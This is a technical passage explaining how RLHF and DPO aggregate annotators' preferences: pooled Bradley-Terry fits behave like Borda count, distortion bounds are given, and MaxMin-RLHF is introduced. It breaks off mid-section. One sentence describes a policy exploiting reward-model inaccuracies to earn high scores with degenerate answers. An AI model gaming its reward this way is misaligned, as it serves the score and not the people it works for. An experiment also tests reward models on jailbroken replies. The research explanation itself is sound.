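# Pooled and group-wise objectives in reinforcement learning from human preferences

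## How people's comparisons train a language model, and where groups enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it, or a similar method, after the model has learned to predict text. These people do not always agree, but the usual method trains on all their comparisons together without using who made them. This is a *pooled* objective. *Group-wise* objectives, prominent since 2024, keep groups of annotators separate (by country or age, for instance), compute a reward or a loss for each group, and combine the results by a stated rule. The two kinds share most of the training procedure, which this section describes first.

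### From a choice to a score

Training starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers. A language model can be seen as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The developers feed it a prompt, draw two answers, and ask a person to pick the better one. They then add the prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$ to the dataset as a triple.

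OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper about whose culture and values the method adopts. The contractors worked from detailed written instructions on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate set of labelers who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. So on roughly a quarter of the comparisons, two people with the same instructions chose differently. The agreement rates don't show how much of this disagreement came from inattention and how much from settled differences of taste or value.

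The makeup of the labeler pool also matters. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 of its labelers, found them more likely to be White and American, and argued that the pool should include members of the groups a model will affect. However, including a group only adds its members' choices to the dataset, and the training objective determines how those choices affect the model.

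To turn choices into scores, the standard pipeline assumes the Bradley-Terry model. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives the usual form:

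$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95% of the time.

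Nobody observes $r$, so the developers fit a *reward model* $r_\phi$ to the choices. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights. Fitting means minimizing the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

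where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. For each comparison the formula takes the probability that the reward model currently gives to the choice the person really made, and penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is close to zero for a choice the model expected and grows without limit for a choice it had all but ruled out.

The formula has no term for who made each comparison. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), leaving this out amounts to assuming that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting preferences are noisy observations of one common truth. Pooling comparisons in this way works as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one. If half the annotators always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other, the best fit gives both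 answers the same score, as it would if every annotator tossed a coin.

The formula also depends only on *differences* between rewards, so adding five points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. This is harmless with a single reward model but causes problems when several groups have their own rewards.

### From a score to a policy

The next step tunes the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy:

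$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the new policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger $\beta$ permits more divergence in their formulas and less here.) Developers usually maximize the objective with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement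 learning algorithm.

The penalty is there because the reward model is an approximation, and a poor one for answers unlike those that people compared. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without the penalty, the policy exploits the reward model's inaccuracies and earns high scores with degenerate answers. The penalty also preserves some variety in what the language model writes.

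This maximization has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A small $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward, so a modest majority among annotators can become near-unanimity in the model's output. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% the other, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either. The answers' Bradley-Terry rewards then differ by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned policy favours the more popular answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1.

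### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

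$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ now serves as the reward, so an answer scores well if the tuned model makes it more likely than the reference model did. Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and the step is larger when this implicit reward scored the losing answer higher. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers from the model.

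DPO still uses the same list of triples, which doesn't record who made each comparison. Rawat points out that DPO "inherits the same aggregation problem", because it changes how the reward is represented but does not settle whose preferences count.

### Three choices about groups

Taking groups into account requires three separate decisions, though people often discuss them as if they were one. An example shows how they differ. A user writes that their elderly mother can no longer live alone and asks what to do. Suppose that annotators in country A mostly prefer an answer advising the user to take her in, while those in country B mostly prefer one recommending a good care home. Annotators in both countries find a third answer, paid help in the mother's own home, acceptable but not ideal. Country A supplied most of the comparisons.

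If the developers pool the comparisons, A's choices dominate the fit. The reward model learns to score taking her in highest, and B's choices look like errors. If the developers keep the comparisons apart, they have one dataset $\mathcal{D}_g$ for each group $g$ and can fit a reward $r_g$ to each, so that B's reward model describes B as faithfully as A's describes A. Separate rewards don't settle what the assistant should tell the user. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the statistical task of learning what each party prefers from the normative task of deciding between the parties, which pooling does implicitly.

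Groups can be given by labels on the annotators, such as country, age band or employer, or inferred from the annotators' choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers them by assigning each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that annotator's choices, refitting the models, and repeating. This requires no demographic data, but it does require knowing which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses the harder case in which that information is also missing.

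Smaller groups fit people's preferences better but leave less data for each model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. To ease it, they use everyone's comparisons to learn a common set of features, then learn only a short list of weights on those features for each person or cluster. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls for evidence that inferred groups are stable as well as predictive.

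**The combining rule.** Write $V_g(\pi)$ for the average reward that group $g$ gets from policy $\pi$ under its own reward model. The common rules are:

- *Weighted average* (utilitarian): maximize $\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)$, with weights $w_g$ that may be equal or follow population.
- *Minimum* (egalitarian, or max-min): maximize $\min_g V_g(\pi)$, the reward of the worst-served group.
- *Product* (Nash): maximize $\prod_g V_g(\pi)$, with all values positive, so that a gain counts for more in a group that has little.

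If each country's weight matches its share of the comparisons and A has a large enough majority, the average favours taking the mother in. The minimum favours paid help at home, because each of the other answers serves one country badly. The product also penalises an answer that gives B almost nothing, but a large enough gain for A can outweigh a moderate loss for B.

Maximizing average reward differs from pooling. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reporting work by Shirali and co-authors, notes that finding the single policy with the best average reward may require annotator identities or group labels, which are often missing in practice.

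Comparisons from group B show how much better one answer is than another for B, but not where B's zero lies. Adding a constant to B's rewards raises the average equally for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest average. It can change which policy has the highest minimum, because B may no longer be the lowest group, and it can also change which has the highest product. Zhong and colleagues fix the zero by assuming one constant common to all parties, and acknowledge that another constant may lead to a different best policy. Identifying the worst-served group therefore requires a decision about how to align the groups' scales, which can't be determined from the comparison data.

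A rule can also combine losses instead of rewards. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute the DPO loss on each group's comparisons and minimize the largest one, called the worst-group loss. The DPO loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, which is not quite the same as how badly it serves the group.

**Group-blind or group-conditioned.** A group-blind policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives every user the same distribution of answers. On the prompt about the mother, it must either favour one answer for everyone or vary its answers at random. A group-conditioned policy $\pi(y\mid x,g)$ also receives the user's group, for example as a line of text added to the prompt, and can advise a user in A to take her in and a user in B to look for a care home. The combining rule then matters much less on this prompt, though it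 still affects training because both groups share one network's weights. However, the system must know or guess where the user comes from, and it may assume that a person holds the views typical of their country. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls for checks against stereotype amplification in models with explicit groups.

Published methods combine these choices in different ways:

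| Method | Comparisons | Combining rule | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Pooled | None stated | Group-blind |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | By group, inferred | Minimum of rewards | Group-blind |
| Zhong and colleagues | By group, given | Average, minimum or product of rewards | Group-blind |
| Ramesh and colleagues | By group, given | Largest loss | Group-conditioned |
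| Park and colleagues | By person or inferred cluster | Several rules, or none | One shared policy, or one per person or cluster |

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust preference optimization together as methods that bring worst-group priorities into policy training. The description is fair, but the two methods differ in where the groups come from, which quantity they use to identify the worst-off group, and whether the finished model is told which group the user belongs to. If only one of them beats a pooled baseline, any of these differences could be the reason.

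## What one reward model learns from pooled annotators

The single reward that pooled training fits blends the tastes of everyone who supplied comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry loss fixes how.

### The average of the groups' choices

Take one prompt and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose that members of group $g$ choose $y_1$ with probability $P_g$, and that group $g$ supplied a share $\alpha_g$ of the comparisons between these answers. The reward model gives the answers a gap of $d = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, and so predicts that $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(d)$. With unlimited data, its average penalty on this pair is

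$$-\sum_g \alpha_g\big[P_g\log\sigma(d) + (1-P_g)\log(1-\sigma(d))\big] = -\big[\bar P\log\sigma(d) + (1-\bar P)\log(1-\sigma(d))\big], \qquad \bar P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$$

The penalty depends on the groups only through $\bar P$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \bar P$, so it is smallest when $\sigma(d) = \bar P$. The pooled model therefore predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons.

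Neither a country's population nor its share of the product's users affects those weights. Suppose 80% of annotators in country A and 20% in country B prefer advice to take an elderly mother in over advice to find her a care home. If A supplied 90% of the comparisons, the pooled win rate for taking her in is 74%, and that advice scores about one point higher. If the countries supplied equal numbers, the win rate is 50% and the two answers score the same, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. Within a country, an annotator who labels 500 pairs counts a hundred times as much as one who labels five.

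With three or more answers, one reward model usually can't match all the averages at once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at 2 to 1 and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ at 3 to 1, then $y_1$ must beat $y_3$ at 6 to 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of groups can break this rule even when every group follows it. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of comparisons. One scores $y_1$ three points above both other answers, and the other scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, three points above $y_3$. In the pooled data, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 73% of the time, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 73% of the time, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 95% of the time. A reward model that matched the two 73% figures would predict 88% for the remaining pair rather than 95%.

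### The fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward makes that compromise by ranking answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the other answers. Their theorem assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that comparisons are unlimited.

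The proof is short, particularly in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's reward is zero. For an answer $y$ this means

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z\neq y} \bar P(y \succ z)$$

So the reward model may mispredict individual pairs, but it matches each answer's total wins. Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same strictly increasing function for every answer. The right side rises with the Borda count. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

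Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, which skips training a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward follows the same order, so the voting rule doesn't change.

Ranking by Borda count is majority rule among the comparisons when there are two answers, but it can overrule a majority when there are more. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Answer $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. If people always choose what they value more, $a$ beats each of the others 60% of the time, and it also has by far the highest average value. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time and $a$ 40% of the time, so the pooled reward ranks $b$ first, with an average win rate of 65% against 60% for $a$.

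Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones, which can benefit bland answers. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries. A third of users want long ones (worth 4 to them, with medium worth 1 and short worth 0), a third want short ones just as strongly, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first, though only narrowly, since a medium summary beats a long one in just 50.3% of comparisons. Home help, the compromise in the dispute about the mother, has no such advantage. If everyone in A ranks taking her in above home help and home help above a care home, everyone in B ranks them the other way round, and nobody makes errors, then home help always wins half its comparisons on average, and the country that supplied more comparisons gets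 its favourite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, in which a hidden factor made some options worth either a lot or nothing. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average utility. They then trained reward models based on a language model, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Some of its comparisons were made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the two groups are sets of instructions, not kinds of people. Because the prompts revealed which instruction applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of a safe reply and a "jailbroken" one, meaning a harmful reply that a chatbot gave to a trick prompt. The model trained for helpfulness alone scored the jailbroken reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the model trained for harmlessness in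 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. This confirms that pooling blends the two standards into one that matches neither set of instructions, but it doesn't test the Borda ordering.

### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Developers rarely draw pairs uniformly. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any distribution from which developers draw the two answers independently, with the average win rate taken over that distribution. The ranking then depends on which answers the developers sample, and more data doesn't remove the dependence. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values $y_1$ at 6 and $y_2$ at 1, and the other values them at 3 and 9, so $y_2$ has the higher average. If these are the only answers, DPO also ranks $y_2$ first. If there is a third answer that both types value at 2, and developers sample all three equally, DPO ranks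 $y_1$ first. Neither type likes the third answer best, but it changes the ranking because $y_1$ beats it more often than $y_2$ does.

To see how often this could matter, they took 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. On a question about considering an electric car, the Borda winner under uniform sampling was an option that Republicans, Democrats and the unaffiliated each ranked second or third. These are calculations from survey answers under an assumed model of choice, not results from trained language models.

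A real reward model also can't score each answer independently, because the same weights score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, the fitted model can score one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other, because the weights that fit most of the comparisons get this one wrong. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win and ignores the size of each majority.

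### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show who might lose when preferences are pooled. A company's chatbot helps high-school students apply to college, and the company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on these preferences, the chatbot mentions the grant less. This helps richer students slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

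The customers are richer than students in general, a bias that better recruitment would fix. But if low-income students were also a minority in a representative sample, each would still cast only one vote per comparison, however much depended on it.

A small calculation shows how much of this strength of feeling gets lost. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by a utility gap of 0.1 and 40% prefer B by a gap of 1. B has the higher average utility, by $0.4 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. If nobody makes errors, A wins 60% of comparisons, exactly as it would if the gaps were reversed. Now let each person choose by the Bradley-Terry model. People who barely prefer A pick it only 52% of the time, little better than a coin toss, while people who strongly prefer B pick it 73% of the time. A's overall win rate is

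$$0.6\,\sigma(0.1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.6 \times 0.525 + 0.4 \times 0.269 \approx 0.42$$

so the pooled model ranks B first, correctly. It puts B's lead at about 0.31, close to the true 0.34. People's errors carry information, because they make more of them when they care less.

How much information depends on how sharply people choose. Let $\eta$ be the sharpness, so that a person with utility gap $t$ picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\eta t)$:

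| Sharpness $\eta$ | Mild supporters who pick A | Strong supporters who pick B | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The logistic function is nearly straight for small gaps, so doubling a small gap roughly doubles its effect on the win rate. For large gaps it flattens out as the win rate approaches 100%. At a sharpness of 5, the strong supporters have already reached this limit, and the pooled fit puts B ahead by only 0.10. Above a sharpness of about 16, it puts A ahead.

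Shirali and colleagues give a starker version, in which 90% of users slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offended users value it 10.5 points below the alternative, which makes its average reward lower than the alternative's, but it still wins 56% of comparisons. Doubling that 10.5-point gap would barely change the win rate.

Annotators may make errors because their preferences are mild, but they also make errors because they are tired or working fast. The Bradley-Terry model can't separate carelessness from indifference.

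Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average from the same data. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0. In one population, half the people value another answer at 3 and half at −1, averaging 1. In a second population, the values are 1 and −3, averaging −1. If people choose without error, half of each population prefers each answer, so any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same result for both populations, and it will be wrong about one of them. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to noisy choices, for any continuous function from reward gaps to choice probabilities.

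Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward does rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. These conditions describe idiosyncratic taste or inattention reasonably well, but they describe the Pell Grant case poorly, because opinion there is far more divided about one kind of answer than about the others. The researchers also warn that if extreme preferences get full weight, a few people with very strong views could dictate the outcome.

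### The case for average reward

Missing the average matters only if the average is the right target. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that it is. Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do as well, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He justified equal weights by impartiality, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. The setting suits language models because a policy is a lottery over answers.

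The usual objection to averaging is that it ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would think the first is fairer. Harsanyi's argument also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

Shirali and colleagues arrive at the average in a different way. Comparisons reveal each user type's rewards only up to an added constant, so someone who wants one policy for everybody might want a rule for combining rewards that ranks answers the same way whatever those constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does this, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, which rules out the minimum and the product. They weight users equally, arguing that unequal weights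 would need a strong justification.

This argument is about what the data can determine and assumes nothing about fairness. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group can reply that the missing constants are a reason to collect better data, or to fix the zero by an explicit assumption, as Zhong and colleagues do. The proof also does not solve the problem of scale. Shirali and colleagues assume that every type turns reward gaps into choices through the same function. If one group simply answers more carefully than another, its fitted gaps come out larger, and the "equal" average gives it more influence. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

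### Why the average requires knowing who chose

For a developer who wants the highest average, the least information about annotators that helps, on Shirali and colleagues' account, is knowing that the same person made two comparisons. DPO in effect replaces the average of the types' choice probabilities with the choice probability of the average type. The error in doing so depends mainly on how much reward gaps vary between people:

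$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for user type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. If half the users always pick one answer and half always pick the other, each person's two choices will agree. If everyone chooses at random, they will agree only half the time. Comparisons linked to the same annotator can therefore distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, while anonymous comparisons can't. Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to estimate the variance and add the correction to the DPO loss. Halpern and colleagues report a stronger result from other researchers, who found that under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types. A developer can then optimize any combining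 rule.

At the other extreme, suppose that one member of every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues then keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Among these pairs, under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks $y_2$ rather than $y_1$ are the product of the types' separate odds, $\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$. The exponent is the average gap times the number of types, so a DPO loss on the unanimous pairs, with the gap rescaled to match, leads to the policy with the best average reward. The drawback is that this method discards every disagreement, but they prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind must do so to find that policy in the limit.

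The experimenters tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts with three invented types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on pooled labels matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous labels on 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. These modest gains required far more labelling, because the experimenters resampled the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed.

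For practical use, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data with those averages. This is a group-wise objective that combines the groups by weighted average. A utilitarian developer therefore has a reason to model groups separately that doesn't depend on wanting to protect minorities.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Developers often have only anonymous comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility developers can lose by training on these. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 1 means that training achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it achieves half of it. They assume that utilities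 range from 0 to 1, that everyone has the same sharpness $\eta$ (their $\beta$, unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty), and that comparisons are unlimited, then look for the population on which each method does worst.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

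which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The proof turns the problem of intensity into a population. Take $\eta = 4.6$, the value at which a person picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. Let about 10.5% of people get utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.05 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so the comparisons give no hint of which answer is special. Yet its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

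The bounds for particular methods differ a good deal:

| Method | No limit on divergence from the reference policy | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Between about $\eta$ and the order of $\eta^2$ | Exponential in $\eta$, or worse |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D(\eta)$, about $\eta/2$ | $D(\eta)$, about $\eta/2$ |

With no limit on divergence from the reference policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at most $D(\eta)^2$. At $\eta = 4.6$ this bound is about 5.5, while no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34.

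The exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the model can give. Suppose most people love answer $c$, get a little value from $a$ and none from $b$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Nearly all comparisons set $a$ or $b$ against $c$. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's votes give $b$ slightly more wins than $a$, and so a higher reward. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$, the KL limit keeps it rare, and RLHF favors $b$ over $a$ even though hardly anyone values $b$. If developers also choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

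It is unclear whether anything this bad occurs in practice. The construction needs comparisons between answers that differ greatly from the reference policy's own output, but developers usually draw the answers from that policy or a similar one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared answers follow the reference policy's distribution, and know only the lower bound of about $\eta$.

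Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem because it never squeezes the comparisons into one score per answer. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each produces an answer and the one that people prefer wins, and it looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to randomize between answers. One of the permitted rivals is the policy $\pi^\circ$ with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against that one too. To turn wins into welfare, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic function by straight lines. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

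$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Let $u$ be the utility from $\pi_N$ and $v$ the utility from $\pi^\circ$. Averaged over people and answers, the left side is at least zero. So $\tfrac14 W(\pi_N) \ge \ell\, W(\pi^\circ)$, where $W$ is average utility, and the distortion is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\eta)$.

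Nash learning is also a pooled objective. It uses the same anonymous comparisons as RLHF, and with only two answers and no limit on divergence, both methods pick whichever answer wins more often. Nash learning's worst-case guarantee is the best available from one comparison per person, but on an ordinary population the gap between the two methods could be much smaller than the bounds suggest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) notes that the unavoidable factor falls towards one as choices become noisier. Noisier choices carry more information about how strongly people prefer an answer, though extracting it takes more comparisons.

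These guarantees all concern the average over the population. A policy can score well on that average while serving a minority badly. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on the minority's loss under a single reward model. Brodkey and colleagues point out that the Nash guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups either, and prove separate guarantees for each group when the policy is given the user's group memberships.

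## Learning one reward per group and raising the lowest

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. The method learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then tunes one policy to raise the lowest average reward among the groups.

### A reward model for each group

Preference datasets rarely record which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from the choices themselves. It uses a form of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data that come from several hidden sources. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with that many reward models, and alternates between two steps:

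1. *Assign.* Each annotator $h$ joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of $h$'s choices taken together:
$$g(h) = \arg\max_g \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h} \log\sigma\big(r_g(x,y_w) - r_g(x,y_l)\big)$$
2. *Refit.* Each reward model trains on the comparisons of its current annotators, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The procedure stops when annotators no longer change groups. It eventually reaches this point if each refit finds the best model for its annotators, because neither reassigning annotators nor refitting models can then make the observed choices less probable. The final groups depend on the starting models. If these are identical, the procedure has no basis for assigning annotators to different groups.

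The assignment puts each annotator entirely in one group, which is risky when an annotator has labelled few comparisons. Suppose one group's model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.6 and another group's model gives each 0.5. After 20 comparisons, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first model is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38 to 1. After five, it is only about 2.5 to 1, but the annotator is still assigned entirely to the first group.

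The number of groups also matters. If it is too small, a minority can end up in the majority's cluster, and the minimum across groups will then not reflect its separate interests. In their simulated tests, Chakraborty and colleagues created two groups of annotators and fitted two models to them. Nobody knows the right number for real annotators, and a cluster may turn out to consist of people who like short answers, or people who label carelessly.

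Small groups have little data each, which is why Park and colleagues learn features from everyone's comparisons and only a short list of weights for each group. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, an earlier version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, work out how much this helps. They describe each answer by $d$ known features and assume that every group's reward depends on the same $k$ combinations of them, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. With $M$ groups and $n$ comparisons per group, the error in each group's reward is at most of the order of

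$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{n} + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M n}}$$

leaving out constants and a smaller term. A group learning alone has an error of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 4,096 features, five combinations and 1,000 groups, sharing reaches the same accuracy with about a fifth of the comparisons per group. With ten groups the formula promises no saving at all, because ten groups are too few to pin down the combinations. Sharing therefore helps most when the "groups" are individuals or small clusters, and may do little for a handful of countries.

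Park and colleagues extend the idea to people who were not among the original annotators. They keep the shared features fixed and use each new person's comparisons to estimate only that person's weights.

### Training toward the lowest reward

With the reward models in hand, Chakraborty and colleagues look for the policy that solves

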